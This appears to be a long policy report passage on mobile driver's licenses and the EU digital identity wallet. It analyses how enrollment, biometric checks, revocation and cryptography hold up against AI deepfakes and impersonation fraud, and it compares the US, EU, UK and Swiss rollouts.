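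### Checking the face on the phone or at the bank

To guard against shared PINs and borrowed phones, a bank could also ask for a selfie, which its server would compare with the portrait in the mDL. This is better than comparing a selfie with a photo of a plastic card, because the state has signed the portrait, so a criminal can't replace it with his own.

A criminal can still mount an injection attack with a generated video of the real holder's face, as he could before the mDL existed. The selfie would matter mainly when the criminal already controls the holder's phone, where he can probably find plenty of pictures of the holder. Bill Fisher, a security engineer on the NIST project, has said that generative AI has overtaken some biometric tools that are less than five or ten years old, Biometric Update reports.

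A face or fingerprint check on the phone is less exposed to this attack. The phone uses its own sensor and compares the result with data it already holds, so a criminal can't send it a video from another country. The bank also never receives the biometric, but it has to trust that the phone and the wallet did the check properly, often with little information about how a particular wallet does it.

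Choong and colleagues considered both designs and built only the local one. They concluded that a server-side match adds a marginal security benefit. They also concluded that it gives criminals a target for injection attacks at scale, requires the bank to look after biometric data, and makes some customers give up. They accept that banks may decide otherwise for particular transactions, and vendors see demand. *Authsignal introduces biometric verification for digital wallet credentials* (Burt, 2026) describes a product that adds a biometric check of the holder to mdoc credentials.

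The local check seems the better default for opening ordinary accounts. For a very large transfer, a bank might reasonably add the selfie, since a thief who has the phone and the PIN would then also need a convincing deepfake. Even then, the selfie should never replace the mDL.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Everything above assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. Image generators don't threaten that assumption, but AI systems that are good at mathematics might. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses, while testing unreleased models, in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that governments chose to withstand quantum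 computers.

The companies named no algorithms in their statement and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve signatures on mDLs. They advise moving to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and replace the family of algorithms that includes elliptic-curve signatures. That advice is only circumstantial evidence that mDL signatures are affected, but it gives issuers reason to take the warning seriously.

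If someone did learn to forge an issuer's signatures, the harm would be much greater than that from a stolen phone. The forger could create a valid credential for any resident of the state or for a person who doesn't exist. Revoking individual credentials would not help, because the state would never have issued the false ones. If forging signatures remained slow and expensive, attackers would probably target issuers first, since a state's key can be used to sign credentials for millions of people, while the key on Maria's phone works only for hers.

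The remedy is to replace the signature algorithm. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's approach to replacing vulnerable algorithms, both for signatures and for the key exchange that protects data in transit. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that the US research organization MITRE found post-quantum key exchange already shipping in products while signatures lagged behind. Both matter for digital credentials. An eavesdropper who records Maria's encrypted presentation today and breaks the encryption in ten years will learn her personal data, but he cannot forge the signature that her bank checked in 2026.

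For credentials, the change would involve every party in the exchange. Issuers would need new signing keys and would have to reissue the credentials on people's phones. Wallets would need new device keys, and some older phones may lack secure hardware that can create them. Standards bodies would have to add the new algorithms to the credential formats, and every verifier would need an update.

The data would also get bigger. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, a signature is 2,420 bytes, and a public key grows from 64 bytes to 1,312. A presentation contains at least three signatures (the issuer's, the device's, and the one on the issuer's certificate) and two public keys. Together these would grow from 320 bytes to almost 9,900. That is no problem over the internet, but it could slow an exchange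 by short-range radio at a shop counter. The tokens that banks' internal systems exchange would grow too. Duende Software's *Preparing IdentityServer for Post-Quantum Cryptography* discusses this trade-off for login systems in general.

Some of this work has started. Apple and Google, whose wallets hold mDLs, were among eight companies that endorsed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), although the statement gives no date for wallets. The Czech identity service MojeID has added post-quantum protections to its service and mobile app, according to Liang's *MojeID introduces post‑quantum digital identity security, with more to come* (2026).

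The new algorithms have been tested for less time than the old ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack did not affect any system in use, but it is a reason to design credentials so that issuers can change the algorithms again later. An issuer can also sign each credential with both an old and a new algorithm, so that a forger has to break both.

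Double signing works only if the verifier requires both signatures. During a long transition, a bank will be tempted to keep accepting credentials that carry only the old signature, because many customers will not have updated their phones. As long as the bank accepts them, a criminal who can forge the old signature can open an account there.

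## Giving the credential to the right person

A criminal who can't forge a state's signature can try to trick the state into issuing him a credential in someone else's name. Suppose he convinces the motor vehicle agency's enrollment app that he is Maria Garcia. The agency signs Maria's real data together with the public key of his phone. When he applies to a bank in her name, he passes the bank's check because the state's signature is valid, his phone holds the matching key, and his own fingerprint unlocks it.

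An impersonator can still use AI to obtain a credential in someone else's name, especially if the issuer lets people enroll from home with a selfie. A deepfake that gets past the issuer's selfie check yields a credential that works at every relying party that accepts it, whereas one that gets past a bank's check yields only an account at that bank.

### From the agency's records to the phone

Enrollment starts with a motor vehicle agency's record of a person, including their portrait. The *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines* from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, require an agency to create that record in person. Remote enrollment can only add a phone to an existing record, which makes it hard to register a fictitious person remotely.

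The agency then has to link the record to the right phone. AAMVA compares this to mailing a plastic card to the address on file. For remote enrollment, the agency must match a biometric against its records and confirm something the applicant has or knows. The factors must be independent. If anyone holding Maria's plastic license can use it to create her online account, the account adds no protection when the license is stolen.

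For the biometric check, NIST recommends in its profile for mDL issuance that the agency compare a live image of the applicant with the portrait in its records and check for spoofing. Because the agency already has the portrait, a criminal can't supply his own and has to look like Maria. NIST's *GenAI* project, which evaluates deepfake detectors, warns that software can turn a social media photo into a realistic deepfake in seconds.

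AAMVA accepts remote enrollment in principle for what it calls post-matched transactions, in which the relying party compares the signed portrait with the person presenting it. A false credential is of limited use there because the criminal's face won't match the portrait. In a pre-matched transaction, the relying party trusts that the phone is already linked to the right person. For these, AAMVA expects the holder to visit the agency or use equipment the agency controls, although it adds that a remote link might be enough at IAL2, the middle of NIST's three identity assurance levels.

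NIST's laboratory bank never checks the applicant's face, so its design appears to be pre-matched. A bank that copies this design should ask each state how it links people to phones. AAMVA recommends, but does not require, that agencies record whether they made that link in person.

### Ways to enroll

An issuer can combine several methods, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it makes difficult | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
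|---|---|---|---|
| Office visit | Injected video and automated attempts | Forged papers, look-alikes, dishonest staff | Staff, offices and travel |
| Reading a passport or ID card chip | Altered data or portraits | Someone else may hold the document | Applicants need a chipped document and a phone that can read it |
| Video call with an agent | Crude fakes | Live deepfakes | Trained staff for every session |
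| Selfie with no agent | Casual use of another person's card | Deepfakes and injection, repeated automatically | Cheap per applicant, but it wrongly rejects some people |

A passport's chip holds data and a portrait that the issuing country has digitally signed, so an AI-made image of a passport can't imitate it. But the chip doesn't establish who is holding the passport, so the issuer of the digital credential still needs to match the person's face to the portrait. A smart card that the owner unlocks with a PIN can establish both that the card is authentic and who is holding it. American driver's licenses generally have no such chip, so a state that wanted this protection would have to read passports, which many residents don't have.

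A kiosk is a compromise between an office visit and a video call. The applicant goes to a booth that the issuer controls, and an agent joins by video. Because the issuer owns the camera and the document scanner, a criminal can't easily substitute his own video or scans.

Mailing the applicant a code is a cheaper addition. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, part of its proofing guidelines, describes mailed codes as a reasonable deterrent against high-volume attacks. A criminal who can generate thousands of faces still has to collect a letter for each one. But NIST warns that relatives can intercept the mail and that criminals can have it forwarded.

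None of these methods fully protects a person who is tricked into enrolling. NIST lists this as a threat to identity proofing and gives the example of someone who sends identity evidence to an attacker posing as an employer. The face and the documents may both be genuine in such a case. NIST requires agents to learn the signs of manipulation and coercion, which gives an attended session an advantage over a selfie app.

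### What the rules allow

NIST allows unsupervised remote proofing at IAL1 and IAL2 but not at IAL3. At IAL2, a provider can verify an applicant with an automated face match, a mailed code, or a digital credential she already holds. The on-site session that IAL3 requires can take place at a kiosk. An agent in the same room must look for materials such as putty or glue on the applicant's face or fingers. If the provider sets up the applicant's login later, it must compare her with the biometric sample from the first session, which stops someone else from taking her place.

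In the United States, a Transportation Security Administration rule sets the conditions under which federal agencies may accept a state's mDL. TSA (2024) requires a state to explain how it confirms that the applicant controls the phone, prevents false matches with other people's records, and detects fake or altered faces. The state must also review repeated failures and decide when to refuse an applicant.

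These requirements apply to remote and in-person enrollment, and TSA leaves the methods to the states. It sets no maximum error rate or fixed number of attempts, so a state can use unsupervised remote enrollment if it persuades TSA that its controls are adequate. An independent auditor must verify the state's account. The auditor needs an accounting license and experience with information security, but not with biometric testing. An audit could therefore confirm that a state uses a liveness check without measuring how many deepfakes the check accepts.

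Unlike IAL3, the EU's level "high" does not specify where the physical comparison must take place. Under the 2024 regulation, a person can enroll in the EU wallet with either an electronic identity already at level high, or one at level substantial together with extra remote procedures that bring the whole process up to high. Someone with a suitable chip card can therefore set up a wallet at home, relying on the check the authorities made when they issued the card. The regulation does not treat a selfie alone as sufficient, but the second route leaves room for automated face checks.

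### What the government tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of independent tests on remote identity checks. Both rounds tested separately how well systems tell genuine documents from fakes, match a selfie to the photo on an ID, and detect whether a live person is in front of the camera. DHS gave the companies' systems anonymous labels. In the second round, it set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure.

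The second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), ran from July 2025 to January 2026. In the table, "active" liveness checks require the user to do something, while "passive" ones only analyze the images.

| Task in RIVR | Systems tested | Systems with acceptable resistance to fraud | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a selfie to an ID photo | 16 | 7, against demographically similar impostors | One vendor reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts |
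| Detect fake documents | 7 | 2 | One system accepted 13.8% of fakes and rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs |
| Active liveness check | 6 | 3 | One accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users |
| Passive liveness check | 12 | 1 | That system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users |

Document validation had the worst results. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one of the seven systems met the minimum on every measure. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine IDs yet accepted over 10 percent of the fakes. Biometric Update says the test used Maryland and California IDs and forgeries from a DHS laboratory, whereas Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Microblink, which sells document checks, also reports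 that nearly half the systems did no better than chance.

This is mainly a problem for banks that accept photos of cards. A motor vehicle agency can look up the license in its own records, so its remote enrollment depends more on the face match and the liveness check.

Face matching worked better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested it with 1,632 volunteers, and ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* notes that, on the median system, demographically similar impostors produced 11 times as many errors. A good match score also doesn't help against a deepfake of Maria, which works by resembling her, so the liveness check has to catch the fraud.

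Liveness checks varied widely in effectiveness. One active system in RIVR stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users, just over the 5 percent limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. DHS found a similar spread in its earlier Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). Four systems stopped all attacks, and the median error rate on screen and printout attacks was 2 percent, but one system failed on 88 percent of those attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The type of smartphone also made a significant difference. An issuer whose contract requires a "liveness check" but not independent test results could buy an effective system or an ineffective one.

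DHS is now extending RIVR to AI-generated documents and deepfakes, according to a September report, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). The department was still opening applications that month, so the rates above predate the extension. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a document test in which DHS independently measures each system's errors on smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit IDs.

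### Why injection is harder to test

The DHS liveness tests covered presentation attacks, in which someone holds a printed photo, a screen or a mask in front of the camera. The software can look for paper texture or a screen's glare. An injection attack bypasses the camera, so those clues may be missing. The issuer then needs other evidence, such as proof that the images came from a real camera on an unmodified phone. Such proof is hard to get when the criminal owns the phone. NIST requires controls against injected and altered media in remote video sessions.

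The RIVR error rates therefore don't show how well the same systems would resist injection. Research results on deepfake detectors are also a poor guide, since NIST reports that detectors perform 45 to 50 percent worse in operational use than in academic evaluations.

An average error rate can mislead even when the test resembles the real attack. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) groups fake documents into "species" by the method used to make them. The same idea applies to deepfakes. Suppose a system stops every deepfake made by nine of ten methods but none made by the other. In a test with equal numbers of deepfakes from each method, it would accept 10 percent of attacks. A criminal who found the method the system misses would succeed every time until the issuer noticed.

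### Replacement phones and revocation

When Maria buys a new phone, she has to enroll again. A criminal can pose as her and say he lost the old phone, which explains why he can't use it to approve the new one. If this recovery process is easier than first enrollment, he will choose it, so a state that required an office visit for the first phone but only a selfie for the second would lose much of the benefit of the visit. NIST encourages providers to register at least two means of logging in at the start, so that fewer people need recovery.

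AAMVA gives agencies three ways to revoke an mDL. They can put it on a revocation list, send an update or deletion to the phone, or wait for the signed data to expire. Remote deletion works only when the phone has a data connection, which a thief can turn off. A revocation list works without reaching the stolen phone, but the relying party has to check it. Short expiry periods limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft, but the phone has to fetch new data more often. AAMVA rates waiting for expiry as the best option for privacy and remote deletion as the worst.

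Revocation also doesn't close accounts that a criminal has already opened. At the laboratory bank, he would have registered a passkey, which keeps working after the state revokes the mDL. The agency usually can't warn the bank, because AAMVA bars designs that could let the issuer see when someone used a credential. The bank would find out only if it asked for the mDL again, for example before a large transfer, and checked for revocation.

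### A small error rate at scale

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A criminal has photos and personal data for 1,000 people. His software makes ten enrollment attempts for each person, or 10,000 in total, and the remote check wrongly accepts 1 percent of them. He gets about 100 false credentials, each usable at every relying party that accepts the state's mDL. (The figure is about 96 if he stops trying once he has a person's credential.)

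| Controls | Attempts that reach the face check | Expected false credentials |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the face check | 10,000 | 100 |
| Three attempts per person | 3,000 | 30 |
| Chip reading; the criminal has documents for 10 of the 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |
| Chip reading and three attempts per person | 30 | 0.3 |

With both controls, the attacker has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one false credential. Chip reading has the larger effect here because he can copy personal data in bulk but has to steal documents one at a time.

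A criminal with data on 10,000 people can try each identity once, stay within the attempt limit, and still get about 100 credentials. To catch this, the agency would also have to look for patterns across applicants, such as many requests from the same phone or network. Chip reading won't stop him if the agency lets people without a chipped document enroll with only a selfie, because he can claim to be one of them.

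Fast revocation reduces how often criminals can use false credentials, though it doesn't reduce the number of false credentials. If criminals present each of the 100 credentials to two new relying parties a day, revoking them after a month allows 6,000 fraudulent uses, compared with 200 if they are revoked after one day.

The assumed 1 percent is lower than the 1.7 percent that RIVR measured for the only passive system that met its standard on attacks. Real attempts also would not be independent, because a criminal who succeeds once will repeat what worked.

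### Insiders and false records

A dishonest employee can defeat all of these checks without a deepfake. If a licensing clerk replaces Maria's portrait with a criminal's, the criminal's own live face will match the record when he enrolls. TSA requires the data in an mDL to match the licensing agency's database, but that rule only ensures that the phone receives an exact copy of the false record.

TSA requires states to protect the systems that manage signing keys. States must screen staff, divide duties so that no one person controls the whole process, review accounts every three months, and disable a departing employee's access within four hours. Utah's *Annex F* maps these requirements onto the state's digital identity program, which covers more than mDLs. But a clerk who edits driver records may never touch the signing system, so these controls may not prevent that clerk from improperly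 changing a portrait. An agency could reduce that risk by requiring a second employee to approve any portrait change and by notifying the person concerned.

An honest clerk can also create a false record by accepting forged papers. One safeguard is to search the agency's portraits for the same face under another name. However, AAMVA recommends issuing the final mDL once the agency has validated the applicant's identity, even if this search is still under way. That saves the applicant a wait, but someone with two identities could use the second credential until the search finds the match.

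### How a failure would show

A bank is unlikely to notice a wrongly issued credential when a criminal presents it, so the first signs would probably appear at the agency. In the example with no extra controls, about 9,900 attempts fail. An agency that normally sees a few hundred failures a week should notice that, if it receives the data. AAMVA allows outside companies to screen applicants first and pass on only some requests, and it advises agencies to agree in advance on what these companies will report about the rest. Without such an agreement, the agency might see only the 100 requests that succeeded and not the thousands that the company saw fail.

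The real holder may then notice a fraudulent enrollment if the agency tells her about it. AAMVA says the agency should do this by some means other than the new phone, such as email or a letter. NIST prefers the postal address at IAL2 and IAL3, which helps if the criminal has taken over her email. The agency can't simply treat a second phone as suspicious, because AAMVA allows one person to hold the same mDL on several devices.

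If the enrolled person is invented, no one will receive the letter and complain. The fraud may be discovered only when a bank investigates unpaid debts, possibly years later, but AAMVA recommends keeping enrollment logs for just two years. Banks could shorten the delay by recording which accounts they opened with an mDL, comparing losses by issuing state, and reporting suspicious cases to the issuing agency. The TSA rule requires federal agencies that accept mDLs, but not banks, to report serious threats to TSA within 72 hours of discovering them. TSA can then suspend federal acceptance of the affected state's mDLs.

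## The European approach

A regulation the European Union adopted in 2024 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, though citizens don't have to use one. It also requires many public and private services to accept wallets from any member state. Many European banks will soon have to accept them, whereas an American bank can decide for itself whether to accept a digital credential.

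### The duties and their dates

The regulation gives member states 24 months to offer a wallet, starting when the Commission's first implementing acts took effect. These acts contain the detailed rules needed to apply the law. The Commission published them on 4 December 2024, and they entered into force on 24 December, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's state information systems authority (RIA). The other dates follow from these acts or later ones.

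| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Offer at least one wallet, free of charge to individuals | Each member state | By 24 December 2026 |
| Accept wallets for online services that require electronic identification | Public bodies | No separate date; applies once wallets exist |
| Accept wallets when a user asks | Private services that must use strong authentication, except micro and small firms | By 24 December 2027 |
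| Accept wallets when a user asks | Very large online platforms that require a login | No separate date |
| Register before requesting data | Relying parties | Detailed rules apply from 24 December 2026 |
| Have the wallet certified | Wallet providers | No separate date; certificates last up to five years |

The deadline for private services to accept a wallet doesn't depend on when their own country launches one. If a government launches its wallet in June 2027, the country's banks will have about six months to work with it before they have to accept it.

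Private services must accept wallets where a law or a contract requires strong (two-factor) authentication for online identification. The regulation mentions banking, telecommunications, energy, transport and health, among other sectors.

The duty to accept wallets clearly covers a bank that must use two factors when customers log in. It less clearly covers opening a new account, because the applicant is not yet a customer whom the bank can authenticate. AI-made documents are a bigger threat at that stage than at login. The preamble only describes wallets as an option for meeting customer due diligence rules. A regulator who wants wallets to replace photos of identity cards at account opening may therefore need a separate rule.

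The regulation also prevents services from relying on wallets alone. They must not disadvantage people who don't use one, and must let them identify themselves by other existing means. A bank will therefore need a fallback, which an impostor can attack. But the regulation doesn't require this to be a photo and a selfie, so a bank could probably offer a chip card check or a branch visit instead.

An impostor also has more to gain from an EU wallet than from an mDL. The wallet lets its holder sign documents with a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Someone who obtained a wallet in another person's name could both pass a lender's identity check and sign the loan agreement.

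### Registering the services that ask for data

Few American programs register the services that ask for an mDL. In the EU, a company that wants to request data from wallets must register in the member state where it is established and declare what it will ask for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) sets out the process:

1. The registrar, a body that the member state designates, checks the company's details against supporting documents or official records. If it can't verify them, it rejects the application.
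2. The member state publishes the entry on a website and in a form that software can read.
3. An authorized provider issues the company an access certificate, which it uses to identify itself to wallets. Only registered companies can get one.
4. If the company gives misleading information, asks for more data than it registered or breaks the law, the registrar can suspend it. The registrar must notify the certificate provider within 24 hours, and the provider then revokes the certificate.

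A fake lender with no certificate could not prove its identity to a wallet, but a criminal could register a real company with a plausible name. The regulation's preamble rules out a pre-authorization process, so registration shows that a company exists and has declared its purpose, but it is weak evidence that the company is honest. The registrar would probably have to wait for the first complaints before acting. Users can report a suspicious request to the data protection authority from within the wallet.

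Protection against excessive requests may vary by country. A second document, the registration certificate, lists the attributes that the company said it would request, so a wallet can warn the user if the company asks for more. The Commission lets each member state decide whether to issue these certificates. Without one, the wallet would have to find out what the company registered in another way, such as by checking the public register.

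### Certifying the wallets

Each member state designates independent bodies to certify its wallets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2981* (2024) requires these bodies to examine the app, the identity scheme behind it and, most important against impersonation, the process for enrolling users. They must also assess vulnerabilities every two years and review the provider's procedures every year.

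The holder's phone is harder to certify because the wallet provider doesn't supply it. The provider has to state what it assumes about the phone and then confirm that the assumptions hold in practice. Many phones contain a chip that can protect the wallet's keys, but the manufacturer or the mobile network may control access to it. The 2024 regulation requires the largest platform companies, which EU competition rules call gatekeepers, to give wallet providers free access to the hardware and software features that their own services use. Until certified chips are available in phones, a wallet can rely on certified hardware outside the phone.

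If an attack makes a wallet unreliable, the member state must suspend it without undue delay, and must withdraw it if the problem isn't fixed within three months. A suspension would push all of that wallet's users onto fallback routes at once, giving criminals more opportunity to impersonate people with deepfakes. The Commission recognizes a similar danger in canceling a wallet's certificate, which could mean revoking every copy of the wallet. Under its rules, certifiers should consider cancellation only when an unfixed vulnerability is likely to affect reliability significantly.

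### Using a wallet in another country

Under the EU's older system, a country that wanted others to recognize its electronic identity had to notify the Commission and go through a peer review. This procedure does not apply to wallets. The member state has its wallet certified and sends the certificate and the assessment report to the Commission, which publishes a machine-readable list of certified wallets. The Commission also publishes the information that relying parties need to check that a wallet and its identity data are genuine.

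Suppose a Finnish woman who works in Spain logs in to the Spanish tax office with a Finnish wallet. The office can verify the data without a special agreement between the two countries, and it must accept the wallet if the service requires electronic identification. It then has to find her tax file. According to the regulation's preamble, the minimum set of identity data is often not enough for this, so the office may have to ask for more information. If it matched her to another woman with the same name and birth date, it could show her that woman's tax records even though the wallet and the signature were genuine.

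Cross-border acceptance also makes each country depend on the others' enrollment checks. Once the duty applies, a German bank that has to accept wallets must accept Italian ones too, so an impostor can look for the member state that is easiest to fool. Common certification rules are meant to prevent such weak points. Extra functions that a country adds to its wallet fall outside this system, and other countries don't have to recognize them.

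### Where the rollout stands

As of 5 December 2026, most EU member states are not ready to provide the digital identity wallet, which is due in 19 days. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had delivered one. Euronews' *EU digital identity wallet* (2026), published a day earlier, named Italy, France and Finland as the leaders, so these are probably the three.

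The wallet vendor iGrant.io also counted three wallets in production in late October, with another eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. Its tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, covers 37 countries, including ten outside the EU.

On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a more pessimistic assessment from Gatis Ozols, a senior official at the Latvian ministry responsible for digital transformation. He said that practically no country would meet the deadline. He and Euronews may have counted different things. People in some countries can already install an app, but the law requires a certified wallet that works across borders. The tracker lists Italy as "Live / Pending", which suggests that at least one of the leading countries still had steps to complete. According to RIA, three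 member states had applied for official approval by May and were expected to have certified wallets by the end of the year.

The table gives the position of several other countries. The Latvian entry comes from Ozols and the rest from iGrant.io.

| Country | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | The AltID app offers age and identity checks but lacks some functions of an EU wallet |
| Germany | The government plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027, nine days late |
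| Poland | Nearly 10 million people use version 2.0 of the mObywatel app, and the government has promised to add EU wallet functions by the end of 2026 |
| Austria | The government has confirmed that it will upgrade its existing app for digital documents |
| Sweden | A first version is due on a test platform in December 2026 |
| Latvia | The government expects to launch in the first half of 2027 and is still working on procurement |
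| Norway | The country is outside the EU but in the European Economic Area, and has until December 2027 |

Poland and Italy start with an advantage because many of their residents already use a state-backed digital identity. Italy's SPID login system has 41.5 million registered users. Romania has had a state login system since 2023 and an electronic identity card since 2025, yet it ranks last in the Union for the use of electronic identity, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

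### Why most countries are late

Ozols gave unfinished certification requirements as one reason. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had warned about this months earlier. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes ENISA as saying that nobody had deployed or certified an EU wallet by early 2026, and that it did not expect a security standard or technical specification by the end of the year. The Commission's own doubts were public by April.

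ENISA opened a consultation on a draft European certification scheme that month, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website. Certification is still legally possible without a European scheme, because the Commission's 2024 rules allow national schemes instead. But each country has to write its own requirements, risk assessment and evaluation plan for its wallet's design. ENISA has €1.6 million to support this work, or about €59,000 per member state if divided equally.

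The Commission also finished some of its own rules late. The regulation gave it until 21 November 2024 to specify how relying parties should register, but it adopted those rules in May 2025. It did not publish the rules for enrolling users until 8 April 2026, according to Namirial, a vendor of digital trust services. That left less than nine months to build an enrollment process that could resist deepfakes and still be easy for the public to use.

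Meanwhile, the technical specifications kept changing. The European Commission's *Letter to member states regarding funding calls 2025* urged governments to treat wallet preparations as urgent. It also said that the shared technical blueprint, the Architecture and Reference Framework, would not be complete until that December and would lead to further changes in key implementing acts. The Commission collected comments on those changes until 5 March 2026. A government that had built its wallet early might have had to alter it, so waiting was partly rational.

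A few months' delay would probably harm protection against impersonation less than a rushed launch. People can keep using existing identity checks during a delay, but a wallet with weak enrollment would expose relying parties throughout the Union. The delay becomes more harmful if banks postpone their own preparations and then have to accept wallets in December 2027 with little experience of how criminals abuse them.

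### What the pilots tested

The Commission co-funded four large-scale pilots that started in 2023, each with public authorities and companies from many countries:

| Pilot | Main uses tested |
|---|---|
| POTENTIAL | Government services, bank accounts, SIM card registration, driving licenses, electronic signatures and prescriptions |
| EWC | Travel credentials, payments and identities for organizations |
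| NOBID | Payments |
| DC4EU | Educational qualifications and social security |

Two further pilots, APTITUDE and WE BUILD, began in 2025.

POTENTIAL's work on bank accounts and SIM cards is the most relevant to AI impersonation, since criminals can use fake documents to get both. However, the pilots were designed mainly to test whether issuers, wallets and relying parties in different countries could work together. Their practical lessons went into the shared technical blueprint, whose later revisions show that the first specifications needed more work.

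The pilots can't show whether wallets reduce fraud. ENISA's statement implies that none of the first four used a certified wallet that was already in general use. Pilot wallets tested by volunteers also don't attract the criminals who would attack them once they could open real accounts across Europe. A bank can use the pilots to plan its software, but it would need data from a live service to estimate how much fraud a wallet will prevent.

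### Is the wallet meant to stop deepfakes?

EU institutions present the wallet mainly as a way to use services across borders and to depend less on large technology companies. Protection against fraud is a secondary aim, and the regulation's preamble does not mention deepfakes. The regulation's legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market.

The preamble's reasoning mentions fraud twice. The European Union expects a common identity framework to reduce identity theft and online fraud and to lower companies' costs. It also justifies the duty on very large platforms partly as a way to protect users from fraud. The European Parliament's *MEPs back plans for an EU-wide digital wallet*, which announced the vote on the law, emphasized that people would be able to identify themselves online without relying on commercial providers.

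The Commission's message to the public is similar. On its wallet website, it promotes using the wallet for education credentials, payments and travel documents. Its question-and-answer page sets out a target of offering every EU citizen a digital identity by 2030. One early product built on the wallet's specifications is an age check. The Commission says Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain are expected to build the check into their wallets or develop their own versions.

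The EU's planned review of the wallet reflects these priorities. Within 24 months of deployment, the Commission must assess demand, availability and usability. The criteria listed in the regulation include the number of users and the presence of services across borders, but not fraud. The wallet could therefore do well in the review without anyone measuring whether it prevents impersonation. A government that wants to use it as a defense against AI impersonation would have to measure that itself.

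### The United Kingdom

The British government announced a national digital ID in September 2025. It would be stored on a phone and contain the holder's name, date of birth, nationality or residency status, and photo. Ministers presented it mainly as a way to prevent illegal work and planned to make it compulsory for proving the right to work by the end of the Parliament, which could run until 2029. Millions of people signed a petition against the plan.

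In January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory part. It still intended to make right-to-work checks digital, but workers would be able to use other documents, such as a passport, instead of the new ID.

How well such checks resist AI impersonation will depend on which methods count as "digital". Reading a passport's chip would give the employer signed data, but a photo of the passport page and a selfie would have the weaknesses that the new credential was supposed to remove. The government could fix this without making the ID compulsory by requiring every accepted method to include signed data or an in-person check.

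British credentials also have no automatic standing in the EU. The EU regulation covers wallets that member states provide, and its procedure for recognizing services from non-EU countries applies to trust services such as electronic signatures. A French bank could choose to accept a British digital ID, but it wouldn't have to.

### Switzerland

Swiss voters approved a state electronic identity on 28 September 2025, with 50.4 percent in favor. They had rejected an earlier law in 2021 under which private companies would have issued the identity. The new identity is free and voluntary, and the federal government both issues it and provides the app, called swiyu. Applicants will be able to enroll at an office or online. Online enrollment will depend on a liveness check to stop deepfakes.

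Before the vote, the Swiss government had planned to start issuing the e-ID in summer 2026 at the earliest. In late October, iGrant.io still listed Switzerland as in a public pilot. The test version of swiyu has been open since March 2025, and any organization can use it to issue or check test credentials. Banks and other relying parties have had more than a year and a half to find problems before they depend on the system, longer than in most EU countries. The German test environment opened in January 2026 and the Polish one in September.

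## The American approach and how the two compare

The United States has no national identity card, and no federal law requires states to issue digital credentials or banks to accept them. Most Americans prove who they are with a driver's license or state ID card, so state motor vehicle agencies sign the mobile driver's licenses (mDLs). Each state decides whether to offer them.

### Why the states issue identity

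State officials generally defend this arrangement. In Government Technology's *Mobile Driver's Licenses, Other Digital Credentials Poised to Grow*, Eric Jorgensen, who ran Arizona's motor vehicle division, called identity a long-standing state responsibility. He and his colleagues wanted federal help but not federal control. Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition opposes a national card, which he told IT Brew would be a disaster for privacy, cost billions of dollars and probably not solve the problem. A mobile driver's license is easier to introduce because state motor vehicle agencies already have records and photos of most adults.

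Congress imposed some uniformity with the REAL ID Act of 2005. The act sets minimum standards that a state's cards must meet before federal agencies may accept them for purposes such as boarding a domestic flight. TSA began enforcing it at airports only in May 2025, according to NewsNation's *TSA lets millions use digital ID*.

The REAL ID rules describe physical cards, so a mobile driver's license (mDL) could not comply with them. TSA's 2024 rule therefore lets states apply for temporary waivers. To get one, a state must meet TSA's conditions on enrollment, key security and audits, and federal agencies may then accept its mDLs. The waivers don't bind banks, but most programs advertise airport security first, so TSA's conditions have become the nearest thing to a national standard for issuing mDLs.

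### Keys from the states, wallets from Apple and Google

A bank that accepts mDLs from 20 states needs each state's public keys and needs to know that they are genuine. AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle agencies, collects the keys and distributes them through its Digital Trust Service. AAMVA's identity director, Michael McCaskill, described the service to Government Technology as the center of the trust framework. In Europe, the Commission publishes the equivalent information under EU law.

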